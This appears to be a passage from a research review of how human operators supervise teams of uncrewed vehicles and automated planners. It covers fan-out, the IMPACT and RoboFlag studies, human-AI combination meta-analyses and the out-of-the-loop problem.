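A simple formula makes the limit on team size easier to think about. Fan-out, the number of machines that one operator can manage at once, depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working well again. For identical machines,

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time.

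If a search aircraft can fly for 55 seconds before it needs attention, and each order takes 5 seconds, fan-out is (55 + 5) / 5 = 12. The operator gives the first aircraft an order, spends 55 seconds on the other eleven, and gets back to the first just as it needs attention. If each order takes 10 seconds, fan-out falls to 65 / 10 = 6.5, so the operator can manage six aircraft. A play that takes 5 seconds to call and lets each aircraft fly for 110 seconds would raise fan-out to 115 / 5 = 23.

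For a mixed team, the operator's workload is the sum of the shares of time that each machine needs. A machine's share is its interaction time divided by the sum of its interaction and neglect times. Six of the original aircraft need 5/60 each, or half of the operator's time in total. Two ground robots that need 10 seconds of attention after every 20 seconds of neglect take a third each. The total is 117%, so one person can't run this team properly. Researchers estimate interaction and neglect times by giving operators a second task and measuring how the robot's performance changes when they turn away from the robot and when they return to it.

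The formula also shows how a flexible interface could help an operator with four robots but not one with eight. In an invented example, a restricted interface has a neglect time of 35 seconds and an interaction time of 5 seconds, so its fan-out is 40 / 5 = 8. If free choice adds two seconds to each order, fan-out drops to 42 / 7 = 6. An operator with four robots is then busy two thirds of the time and has time to give the better orders, but an operator with eight would need 133% of the time available. A well-chosen order might also lengthen neglect time, but quite small delays can make a flexible interface a disadvantage when there are many robots.

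Fan-out is an optimistic estimate because it assumes that vehicles need attention one at a time. If all twelve search aircraft need attention at the same moment, the last one waits 55 seconds and the average wait is 27.5 seconds. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Mulitple UAVs* (2014) explains that people can solve only one complex problem at a time, so such problems form a queue, and longer waits reduce the number of vehicles that an operator can effectively control. Vehicles may also wait because an overloaded operator does not realise that they need help. Handling problems in a better order shortens the queue but does not reduce these waits.

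Switching between vehicles may itself take time, since the operator has to recall what each one was doing. Squire and Parasuraman (2010) studied this switching in people supervising several semi-autonomous robots, in *Effects of automation and task load on task switching during human supervision*. If each switch takes a few seconds, those seconds should count as interaction time, and measurements with a single robot will not include them.

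One remedy is for software to show the operator which robot to help next, which in theory can greatly reduce waiting. If three failures take 5, 10 and 30 seconds to fix, an operator who starts with the shortest finishes them after 5, 15 and 45 seconds, an average of about 22 seconds. Starting with the longest gives an average of about 38.

*Task switching and single vs multiple alarms* describes two experiments that tested this kind of help. The first compared alarms for every robot in trouble, alarms shown one at a time in order of arrival, and no alarms. In the second, the failures varied in difficulty, so the software could present the shortest job first. In both experiments, operators did worse than predicted when the software directed their attention, possibly because people switch tasks more easily when they have chosen the new task themselves. If so, software that chooses what the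 operator looks at next takes away some of the operator's control and improves efficiency less than the theory predicts.

The evidence on attention aids is mixed, however. Four other experiments, with 80 participants in all, suggested that operators of several robots benefit from help in managing their attention. An aid that highlights problems and lets the operator choose the order in which to handle them may be a reasonable compromise, though the theoretical gain from handling the shortest ones first then depends on the operator choosing well.

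A larger fan-out also doesn't guarantee a better result. The operator in the earlier example can give twelve aircraft 5-second orders or six aircraft 10-second orders. If the shorter orders make each aircraft only 40% as useful, the twelve do as much as 4.8 aircraft given 10-second orders, which is less than the six would do. So a designer who maximises the number of vehicles per operator may end up with a worse team as well as a busier operator.

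Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* that features of the task and the environment also limited what several operators could do with a group of robots. They saw signs of spare capacity that appeared only when the operators coordinated with each other, which a formula for one operator can't capture.

### The IMPACT control station

RoboFlag was a short, fast game with identical robots. The job is slower and more varied in IMPACT, the US Air Force Research Laboratory's control station for defending a military base. Simulated aircraft, ground vehicles and boats patrol until something happens. For example, a chat message might report an unidentified boat, and the operator then has to send a vehicle to investigate.

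To watch a building from the air, the operator selects the surveillance play and the building. Software recommends an aircraft based on travel time, fuel and weather, and a planner finds the quickest route that avoids no-fly zones. As with Playbook, the operator can accept the result or specify more details. The operator can also move a vehicle with the keyboard and mouse.

Seven volunteers from an Air Force base took part in a first trial, and six finished it. Each had six vehicles and 13 plays available, and called about five plays in 20 minutes. The trial mainly served to find faults in the interface.

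The main test had eight participants with relevant military experience, twelve vehicles and 25 plays. After a full day of training, each participant completed hour-long trials with both control stations, IMPACT and a baseline, at each of two levels of mission complexity. The baseline represented the best existing practice but had no interface for calling plays.

With IMPACT, participants did better on several measures of mission performance, needed significantly fewer mouse clicks to carry out plays, and rated the system as more usable. In *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*, Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017) concluded that the approach supports effective management of a dozen simulated vehicles.

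The sample of eight is small, but it is more informative because each person used both stations, which largely cancels out differences in skill. The baseline is a bigger problem because it lacked more than IMPACT's plays. IMPACT also had software that recommended vehicles, displays that explained the software's plans, a list of pending tasks, and an option to ask questions aloud, any of which could have produced much of the gain. The test is therefore good evidence that IMPACT as a whole beats the older station, but weak evidence about the effect of delegation.

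The claim about a dozen vehicles also depends on the pace of the work. The eight participants called 388 plays in their 16 hours with IMPACT, or one every two and a half minutes, which is about two per vehicle per hour. A remote sensor operator watched the video feeds for them and reported what they showed. Someone who also had to watch twelve feeds would almost certainly manage fewer vehicles. In the search for the missing boat, where most of the job is interpreting the video, the same station might support only a few aircraft.

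Participants could call plays by mouse, touch or speech. Of the 388 calls, three used speech, none used touch and the rest used the mouse. The speech software got about 23% of words wrong even when people used phrases it was supposed to know, and some participants found the touchscreen too imprecise. Despite the errors, participants often used speech to ask for information, such as which vehicle could reach the flight line first.

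Two of the people who called a play by voice forgot to confirm it. They left the window open, called other plays, and came back later, so spoken calls took 14 minutes on average to complete. Two cases are very few, but they illustrate a danger of delegation that may not show up in mission scores. An operator with full authority and a clear intention may think a vehicle is on its way when it hasn't received the order.

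### Who assigns the work

In a later experiment with the same control station, 12 participants worked with another person and 12 with an autonomous teammate (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022, *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface for Unmanned Vehicle Tasks*). Each partner had a separate set of vehicles. Every participant completed four 30-minute trials, which covered two ways of organising the team at two levels of mission complexity. The participant supervised the teammate in the operator-driven version, while the two worked as partners with their own roles in the role-driven version.

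The role-driven teams did better on every measure of team performance, and the participants reported less workload. The participants had less say over the teammate's work in this arrangement, and the team performed better as a result, which is hard to reconcile with the hope that people never have to give up control. They still directed their own vehicles, though, so they mostly gave up the job of managing the teammate. That may be a good trade when the teammate is competent and the roles fit the mission, but it would be a bad one if neither role covered an event and each partner left it to the other.

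Performance was no different with a human teammate than with an autonomous one, but with 12 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Pairs of people communicated more, and participants rated a human partner as more trustworthy and reliable.

Participants liked the display that listed each partner's tasks. On a five-point scale, they gave it 4.46 for putting tasks in the right order and 4.42 for making the next steps clear. These ratings measure how clear the display seemed, which is related to awareness but isn't a test of it. Participants also wanted to see the status of each task, and who had it, without opening another window, so Frost and colleagues redesigned the display to show both.

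Pilots who command uncrewed aircraft from a cockpit have even less time to manage a team. In a simulator, German Air Force pilots tried a central planner that let them specify each job closely or leave the details to the software.

The cockpit display showed the plan on a timeline as well as a map. A map shows where the aircraft will go, but not which jobs must wait for others. On the timeline, a pilot who inserts a job can immediately see which others it delays. The design is a sensible way to address the RoboFlag problem, because pilots can give the quickest command without choosing an aircraft and save the finer choices for jobs that deserve them. It gives pilots authority, but whether it gives them enough awareness to know when a job deserves a closer look depends on how well they read the timeline while flying their own aircraft.

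### One waypoint for four robots

A pilot study at the US Military Academy at West Point, presented in 2025 as *Integrating Human-Robot Teaming Dynamics into Mission Planning Tools for Transparent Tactics*, made an unusually clean comparison of detailed and broad orders. Aldridge, Errico and colleagues asked 22 people aged 19 to 77 (cadets, other Army personnel and civilians) to move four simulated robots across a field in a wedge formation. The robots had to stop at three lines on the way, where the participant radioed a superior for permission to continue.

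Each participant did two versions of the mission, in random order. In one, they placed a separate waypoint for every robot at every line, 12 in all. In the other, they placed one waypoint per line for the whole team, and the robots kept the formation themselves. Every 30 seconds, a researcher asked a yes-or-no question to test awareness, such as whether the robots could crash into each other.

| Average result | A waypoint for each robot | One waypoint for the team |
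|---|---|---|
| Formation score, out of 12 | 9.45 | 12 |
| Correct answers to awareness questions | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Time to finish | 4.05 minutes | 4.32 minutes |
| Reported workload, out of 100 | 14.2 | 12.5 |
| Usability, out of 100 | 68.9 | 69.4 |

Only the differences in formation and awareness were statistically significant. We can learn almost nothing about the participants from the formation result, because with team waypoints the software held a perfect wedge and everyone automatically scored 12. The result does show how hard the manual version was, since only six people kept a perfect formation without near-collisions and four had collisions.

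More automation improved participants' awareness, which is the opposite of the out-of-the-loop problem. Participants with team waypoints made their plan before the robots set off, so afterwards they had little to do except watch, listen and ask for permission. Those who placed 12 waypoints during the mission had less attention to spare.

This result has limitations. Someone who guesses will get about half of the yes-or-no questions right, and some questions, such as whether the map showed any water, had little to do with controlling the robots. Participants had trouble with the water question, but the result stayed significant without it. The two versions also used different planning software. Researchers expect automation to damage awareness when operators get bored or forget how to steer a robot, and a four-minute mission across flat ground is too short for either to happen.

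It is a little surprising that speed did not differ, since one version needed only a quarter as many waypoints. Timing ran from the robots' start to the third line, so it may even have left out the planning that participants with team waypoints did in advance. The times may have been similar partly because the robots took the same route in both versions and waited for permission at each line. Aldridge and colleagues had also expected lower workload, and think a harder mission might reveal it. Their calculation had called for 36 participants, but they recruited fewer because this was a pilot study.

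Team waypoints also gave participants fewer commands. They could not move one robot out of the wedge to avoid an obstacle, but this did not hurt them because there were no obstacles. A collision only put a red circle on the screen and did not stop the robots. The experiment would have needed a situation where one robot had to act differently from the others to test what participants lost by commanding only the group.

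### What the scores say about control

All of these experiments changed what the operator had authority to order, but their main results bear on different parts of control.

| Experiment | What changed | Main measures | Part of control they tell us about |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFlag | Waypoints, plays or both; size of the group | Success, speed, reported workload | Influence, because extra commands improved results |
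| IMPACT | Whole control station | Mission performance, clicks, usability | Influence, mixed with the quality of the software |
| Partner experiment | Supervising a teammate or sharing roles | Team performance, workload, trust | The cost of authority over a teammate |
| West Point | Orders to each robot or to the team | Formation, awareness questions, time, workload | Awareness |

These experiments cover timely intervention worst. RoboFlag operators had to react to their opponents, and slow reactions would have hurt their results, but a success rate doesn't show whether an operator caught an error in three seconds or never saw it and won anyway. The alarm experiments are more relevant because participants had to deal with failures, although they tested ways of scheduling repairs rather than different depths of delegation.

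The people who ran these experiments had often built the systems they tested. Miller, who developed Playbook, was one of the RoboFlag researchers, and the IMPACT and West Point teams each tested their own tools. Developers know how to train people on their system and which missions suit it. This doesn't make the results wrong, and the developers did report some unfavorable ones, such as the lost advantage with eight robots and the failure of touch and speech. But an independent team would probably have chosen harder baselines and might have included events that no play was designed to handle.

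Better performance doesn't always mean a larger role for the person. In another experiment, participants had to surround moving targets with a team of robots. They succeeded 63% of the time by hand and 89% with the help of a program called RoboLeader. The fully automated version of RoboLeader, which left the operator the least to do, scored higher than the version that gave only partial assistance.

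The two results are compatible because the jobs differ. Surrounding a target is a geometrical problem that software can solve once it has all the positions, so a person's adjustments are more likely to make the answer worse. In RoboFlag, the plays were crude and the opponents changed their approach, so the automation often made errors that a person could see. Extra control improved the outcome because operators could correct these errors and, with only four robots to look after, had time to notice them.

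## Experiments on people guiding automated planners

An automated planner is software that assigns tasks or routes to machines by optimising a stated objective. It makes fewer obvious errors than the crude plays in RoboFlag and can rearrange a small team's work in about a second. In experiments, whether people still improved the result depended heavily on which part of the planner's work they tried to change.

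### How a planner scores a plan

A typical planner gives each candidate plan a score and picks the plan with the highest one. The score is often a weighted sum,

*U* = *w*₁*q*₁ + *w*₂*q*₂ + …,

where each *q* measures something that the designer thought important, such as the share of the area that the vehicles will cover, and each *w* sets how much it counts. An operator who changes the weights is delegating by policy.

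In an invented example, the planner for the twelve search aircraft has two candidate plans. The wide plan covers 90% of the remaining sea but watches only 30% of the drifting objects already found. The close plan covers 50% of the sea and watches 80% of the objects.

| Weight on area | Weight on objects | Score of the wide plan | Score of the close plan | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.915 | 0.540 | Wide |
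| 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.345 | 0.825 | Close |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.200 | 1.300 | Close |

Swapping the two weights alone reverses the choice of plan. The planner chooses the wide plan only when the weight on area is more than 1.25 times the weight on objects. An operator who keeps the area weight at 1.0 and raises the objects weight from 0.05 to 0.75 therefore gets the same plan, and might wrongly conclude that the setting does nothing.

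If the planner finds the plan *p*\* with the highest score *U*(*p*\*), a person can't raise the score by overriding it. A person can still help if the planner stops before finding the best plan, works from wrong facts, or uses a score that doesn't capture what people want from the mission.

### Guiding a decentralised planner

In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues tested a planner of this kind with one operator and four simulated vehicles: a helicopter, a fixed-wing aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft. The team had to find moving targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones.

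The planner is decentralised, which means that each vehicle carries its own copy and no central computer assigns the work. The vehicles divide the tasks by auction:

1. Each vehicle selects the tasks that would add most to the score of its own plan, and bids the amount that each would add.
2. Neighbouring vehicles compare bids, and each task goes to the highest bidder.
3. The vehicles repeat these steps until no two of them hold the same task.

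If a task would raise one aircraft's plan from 10 points to 13 and another's from 10 to 12, the first aircraft bids 3, the second bids 2, and the first gets the task. The vehicles can do this without data on each other's positions, and they can continue if they lose contact with the operator.

When a vehicle has time to spare, the planner chooses the search path most likely to reveal new targets. But it plans only four waypoints ahead, because the computation grows exponentially with the length of the path. The vehicle may therefore keep searching nearby while a more promising area further away goes unsearched.

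The operator could mark an area for the team to search, but could not steer a vehicle or choose which vehicle did a task. The operator could accept, reject or change the planner's proposals. The operator changed a proposal by dragging an unassigned task into the plan. The software then recalculated the plan, or returned the task if no vehicle could fit it in. Only the operator could classify a target as hostile or approve a weapon launch.

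Thirty-one people each completed three ten-minute missions, in which the software proposed a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Only nine consistently considered the proposals when prompted. Cummings and colleagues analysed those nine, who changed about 30% of the plans. For comparison, one "perfectly obedient" operator completed 27 missions, accepted every plan, and never added a search area.

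| Measure | Nine guiding operators compared with the obedient one |
|---|---|
| Targets found | More than 20% better at every interval, and up to 50% better |
| Area covered | Up to 30% better, but no significant difference with prompts every 120 seconds |
| Time spent tracking known targets | No measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

With prompts every 120 seconds, the guiding operators covered about the same area as the obedient operator but found over 20% more targets. They must have improved where or when the vehicles searched, as one would expect if they were making up for the planner's short horizon. Tracking is different because it requires fast, precise calculation of where several moving targets will be and when to revisit each. The software already kept track of targets 79% to 99% of the time, so people had little room to improve it.

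The gain of up to 50% better reflects what a cooperative operator can achieve than what an average one will. The nine performed significantly better than the other 22, who had the same commands. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, found that operators who ignored the prompts and imposed rapid changes of plan increased their own workload and made the team perform worse.

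Part of the gain in area covered may also have come from people compensating for short replanning intervals, a problem that an engineer could fix by lengthening the interval. The planner covered more area by itself when it replanned less often, because the vehicles then spent more time searching. The gain in targets found is harder to explain this way because it persisted at every interval.

The nine operators who guided the planner were busy 44% of the time on average, not counting time spent watching. Cummings and colleagues cite earlier research in which performance fell once operators were busy more than 70% of the time, so these operators probably had attention to spare.

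### Changing the objective during a mission

The operators in that experiment could change the plan but not the way the planner scored it. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues let some operators change the scoring. Their planner scored plans on five goals: the area covered, the search tasks the operator had created, the tracking of targets, the destruction of hostile targets, and fuel efficiency. A goal had a weight of 1.0 when switched on and 0.05 when switched off. For destroying targets, "off" meant a weight of 0, so that the software would not plan a strike without permission.

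Thirty people took part in three groups. One group had a fixed objective, another could switch on one goal at a time, and the third could switch on any combination of goals. Each person completed two 20-minute missions, one with constant orders and one with new orders every five minutes.

The groups did not differ significantly in overall mission performance or in how much of the time they were busy, but they did differ in awareness. People who could combine goals were better than the fixed-objective group at reclassifying targets after new intelligence arrived, and they answered questions about the mission more accurately than the single-goal group. When the orders kept changing, they also replied faster to some messages than the fixed-objective group, which suggests they had more spare attention. Clare and colleagues think managing the goals kept these operators more engaged with the mission.

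The single-goal group had more mixed results. When the orders made finding targets the top priority, they found more targets in the first five minutes than either other group. But they changed the objective 28.3 times per mission on average, compared with 12.4 for people who could combine goals, and three of them destroyed a hostile target while their orders forbade it. Every launch required the operator's approval, so these three approved strikes that the approval step was meant to prevent. Clare and colleagues could not tell whether inexperience, poor training or poor design was to blame.

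Operators who could combine goals gave themselves the highest ratings for performance and confidence, but their missions went no better overall. One of them still complained, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

The experiment shows that giving operators control over the weights can improve their awareness without measurably adding to their workload. Because it did not include missions run by the planner alone, it does not show that operators chose better weights than an engineer could have set beforehand.

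In an earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues, reviewed by Clare and colleagues, six people planned missions for several uncrewed aircraft, with instructions to favour valuable targets and short missions. Judged by those two criteria, the best plans came from an interface that did not let people change the weights in the planner's objective. Discussions afterwards revealed that the participants had also considered risk and distance, according to their own tolerances. They gave their highest ratings to the interface with the most control over the objective.

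It is unclear whether those people planned badly or had a better objective. Their control reduced performance if their commander cared only about value and speed, but if the commander also cared about losing aircraft, the score was incomplete and the lower-scoring plans may have been the right ones. An organisation should decide which objectives matter before it gives operators control of the weights, because it can't tell from a mission score alone whether operators used good judgement or disobeyed.

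### An agent that advises the operator

Software can also advise the operator directly. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, built such an agent for an operator searching a simulated town with six drones. Software assigned the drones to areas, and the operator checked possible sightings and freed stuck drones. The operator could also change settings such as the drones' altitude, their speed, and the confidence level at which the image software raised an alert.

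To build the agent, Barr and colleagues recorded people doing this job without advice. They generated about 1,000 synthetic missions by slightly altering the recorded ones, and used them to train a model that predicts the long-term value of an action. During a mission, the agent ranks the available actions and displays the best three, which the operator can ignore.

Each participant completed four 20-minute missions, two with the agent and two without. With the agent, participants found 20% more targets (*p* = 0.04) and scanned 26.2% more of the area (*p* = 0.002). Reported workload was almost the same, at 57.52 with the agent and 58.94 without it. The statistical tests were one-sided, so they could detect only an improvement. A two-sided test would have given a *p*-value of about 0.08 for targets, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the evidence is stronger for the increase in area scanned.

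People changed the search settings or the difficulty rating of an area 6.75 times per mission with the agent and 2.25 times without it. Of the 6.75 changes, 4.25 came directly from the agent's advice, and the operators made the other 2.5 on their own initiative. The advice therefore seems to have increased the operators' influence by adding to their own changes instead of replacing them. It prompted them to use commands that they already had but seldom used.

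When the agent was available, operators also preferred to handle alerts on its list over other alerts. The list had blind spots because the agent could not interpret the map or the intelligence messages well enough to judge where people were likely to be. An operator who worked through the top three suggestions all day might gradually stop making those judgements, though these missions were too short to show this.

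The advice probably increased what operators achieved and left their independent contribution about the same. Two further tests would make this clearer. One would have software carry out the advice automatically, to see whether operators improved the results by choosing what to accept or reject. The other would include some bad suggestions, because operators who accept good and bad advice alike have authority over the drones but add no judgement of their own.

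### When a combination beats the better of the two

Most studies of people working with AI test tasks simpler than managing a fleet. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

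| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Combination against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person alone was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone was better than the person | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the two together did worse than the better of them alone. In one set of tasks in the analysis, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, while people advised by the AI reached only 69%. When identifying birds, people scored 81% and the AI 73%, and the combination reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That judgement mattered a great deal because a person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems.

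The loss appeared to be fading in newer work. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022–23. But a later analysis of generative AI by the same researchers, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found the loss again. It used AI agents to find and read the studies, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, combinations fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments.

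The later analysis also casts some doubt on the most encouraging result from 2024. Human-AI combinations beat people alone by a wide margin where the AI was stronger, but not where the person was stronger. A skilled person may therefore gain less from working with generative AI than the bird example suggests. The researchers ran only small checks of the automated pipeline, and they treat comparisons between types of study as exploratory.

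These averages apply best to the parts of an operator's job where the software and the operator both judge the same thing, such as whether a dark shape is a boat. In most of the decision tasks from the 2024 analysis, the AI and the person each made a complete decision about the same question. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the work in advance. Their average was positive, at 0.22, but far from statistically significant. The 2026 analysis also linked a division of labour with better results. This fits the experiment with the decentralised planner, where people improved the search by choosing areas and left the tracking to the software.

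### Performance and responsibility

Human control is most likely to improve performance when the operator knows something that the planner doesn't, can look further ahead, or has received new priorities. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) describes a system for directing robot swarms that gives the operator six ways to step in, and reports that these significantly improve performance. In one case, a four-legged robot finds a leaking container and the operator starts the repair procedure.

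When the task is fixed and the software has good information, human input tends to reduce performance. *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026) compared three ways of running a two-armed robot. Shared control between operator and robot worked better than manual remote control, but fully automatic operation gave the best results under predefined laboratory conditions, which favour automation because nothing unexpected happens.

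An organisation may still want a person to decide, and average accuracy can overstate the harm of this because it counts every error equally. In the hotel-review task, the AI alone would make 270 errors in 1,000 judgements, and the person and AI together would make 310. Suppose, for illustration, that a system for identifying targets had the same error rates, and that a grave error did as much harm as 11 ordinary ones. If the person prevented four grave errors per 1,000 judgements, the total harm would be the same with or without the person, despite the 40 extra errors. If the person prevented five or more, human control would reduce the total harm even though it lowered accuracy.

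If the person prevents too few grave errors to make up for the other errors, the case for keeping them rests on responsibility. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that law, ethics or safety can rule out full automation, and the team may then only need to outperform the person working alone. Weapon release is the clearest example in these experiments. Cummings and colleagues reserved it for the operator. The obedient operator also had to approve launches, so their results can't show how much this requirement reduced performance.

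Keeping a person for this reason makes sense only if the person judges each case. The obedient operator generally responded to the planner in less than half a second. A log of those missions would list a human approval for every plan, but the vehicles would have followed the same plans if a script had clicked the button.

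## Experiments in which automation weakened the operator, and the remedies tested

Approving every plan in half a second did no harm as long as the planner worked. If it had failed, the operator would have had to take over a mission they had barely looked at. Some experiments therefore make the automation break down or give bad advice. They provide the best evidence that more automation can leave people with less control, because they test whether someone can still step in when the automation goes wrong.

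### The out-of-the-loop problem

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers automate a job because they consider people slow and unreliable, but leave people the parts that the designers can't automate. These usually include watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People are bad at watching for rare events, and they get worse at a job they seldom do by hand. Takeovers also tend to happen in unusual conditions, which demand more skill than the routine work did. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may require the most spending on training that person.

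Bainbridge's argument also applies to fleets. Zou and Borst (2025) discuss software that manages drone traffic near airports, where a person still has to supervise because a mistake could cause a collision with a crewed aircraft. They cite Bainbridge for the point that higher automation generally makes supervision harder, and add that operators may not understand the software's decisions without extra support.

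Endsley and Kiris tested the out-of-the-loop problem in 1995. Their participants did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions. When the program failed, people took longer to decide what to do, and this slowness went together with low situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris considered three possible causes of lost awareness:

1. People get complacent and stop checking a machine that has been right for a long time.
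2. They receive decisions passively instead of working them out.
3. The automation changes the feedback they get. For example, an operator who no longer steers an aircraft may not notice that it has become sluggish.

The researchers judged that passive processing was the most likely cause in their experiment. If they were right, a louder alarm would help only a little, because it would alert operators to a problem without giving them the understanding they would have built up by making the decisions. People who kept more control over the task also stayed more aware, and many designers took this as a reason to prefer medium levels of automation.

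Operators can lose track of the machine's settings as well as the mission. Endsley's list of accidents includes the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, possibly caused by the crew entering a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees.

Keeping one important decision may help people stay alert, but only if they think about that decision. In an experiment on partly automated weapons, *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), the computer found and identified the target and the pilot decided whether to fire. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task in this version than under full automation. The paper recommends leaving weapon release to the pilot because of these results, rather than for reasons of moral responsibility.

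### Combining 18 experiments

Individual experiments disagreed about these effects, and most were too small to settle the matter. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, led by Onnasch. It tested the prediction that more automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but makes performance worse when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

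The researchers first defined degrees of automation using the four stages of acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Other things being equal, a system had a higher degree of automation if it worked at a higher level within a stage, at a later stage, or across more stages. For example, software that marks possible boats in the pictures automates analysis. Software that also chooses which one to inspect has a higher degree of automation, and software that sends the aircraft without asking has a higher one still. The rule can't rank two systems if one does more at an early stage and the other does more at a later stage, but none of the 18 experiments compared such systems.

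Few of the experiments had reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis compared rankings. The researchers calculated Kendall's τ for each experiment and averaged the results. The value is +1 if a score rises significantly with every increase in automation, −1 if it falls every time, and 0 if there is no consistent direction. Suppose an experiment has three degrees of automation, and people do better with the highest than with the other two, which don't differ. Two of the three pairs favour more automation and one is a tie. With the usual correction for ties, τ = 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82.

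| Measure | Experiments | Average τ | Effect of more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | Better |
| Performance by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | Worse |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 | Lower on average, though two experiments found a strong increase |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Lower in five experiments, unchanged in four, higher in two |

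The benefit in routine work is well established. The losses are less certain, partly because the researchers used one-sided tests, which could detect only effects in the direction they had predicted. With two-sided tests, the *p*-value would be about 0.06 for performance after a breakdown and 0.10 for awareness.

Six experiments compared systems that only analysed information with systems that also selected an action. τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. The researchers suggest that people stay aware of the situation when they choose the action themselves, and become much more vulnerable when software chooses it. If so, plays and automated planners carry this risk, because both choose actions for the operator. However, the −0.90 is a weak basis for a general rule, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. The same three people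 ran both, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis.

The meta-analysis also provides little direct evidence about operators with many machines. Two of its experiments involved uncrewed aircraft. Routine performance got worse as automation increased in the experiment by Calhoun, Draper and Ruff, and showed no consistent change in the one by Cummings and Mitchell. Neither experiment found a loss of awareness or measured how well operators took over after a breakdown.

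Medium automation did not turn out to be a safe compromise either. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate levels as a way of keeping people involved. In that experiment, situation awareness and reported workload both rose with automation, the opposite of the average result. The meta-analysis found no level below which designers could add automation without risking performance after a failure. It advised only that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions if taking over by hand is a serious concern.

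Even when the trade-off is real, how much to automate depends partly on how often the automation breaks down. Suppose that extra automation saves a search team ten minutes of work per hour, but that each breakdown adds 500 more minutes of work than it would have with less automation. With one breakdown every 100 hours, the team loses an average of five minutes per hour, so it could reasonably accept the extra automation, even though its operator would be less able to intervene. With one every 25 hours, the team loses 20 minutes per hour, and the extra automation isn't worth having.

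### The dispute over a nuclear control room

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, so it is unclear whether automation weakens professionals in the same way. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. A computerised procedure system helped crews test the plant's pressure relief system. Crews used a manual version and three increasingly automated ones, and had to deal with a valve that failed to close.

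More automation did not measurably worsen the crews' handling of the failure, and it improved their awareness scores. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections. The most convincing is that the fault was in a plant valve, while the procedure system kept working. Software that helps people manage faults should help them manage this one too. The lumberjack model predicts trouble when the software itself stops working or gives wrong instructions.

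For the search operator, this is the difference between an aircraft with a failing engine and a planner that fails to account for closed airspace. A good planner can reassign the damaged aircraft's strip in a second, so more automation probably helps with the engine failure. But an operator who has left all the routes to the planner is less able to notice the airspace error. Both groups of researchers could therefore be right about the failures they studied.

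Their second objection is that the awareness measure partly reflects general knowledge of the plant. Jamieson and Skraaning asked operators how important various readings were in a given situation, rather than what the readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether it is open.

The crews also reported more out-of-the-loop problems with higher automation, and Wickens and colleagues complain that Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings too little weight. The ratings deserve some attention, but people can feel detached from a task and still perform it well. The last two objections are that the study had no measure of routine performance, and that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to detect a moderate loss. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show there is no effect. A Bayesian analysis would have been more informative,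 because it compares how well the data fit an effect and no effect.

Despite these flaws, Jamieson and Skraaning have a good point about the rest of the evidence. They argued in an earlier exchange that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so researchers should derive principles directly from studies of complex workplaces instead of extrapolating from simple tasks. Professionals may have protective habits, such as cross-checking instruments, that students with a few hours of practice lack. But professionals also have more skill to lose over the years. Wickens and colleagues accept that the meta-analysis lacked professionals in realistic settings and consider its relevance to such work an open question.

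Studies of partly automated cars also disagree about mental workload. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, note that some found it lower than ideal when the car did part of the driving, while others found it about the same as in manual driving.

### Feeling in control

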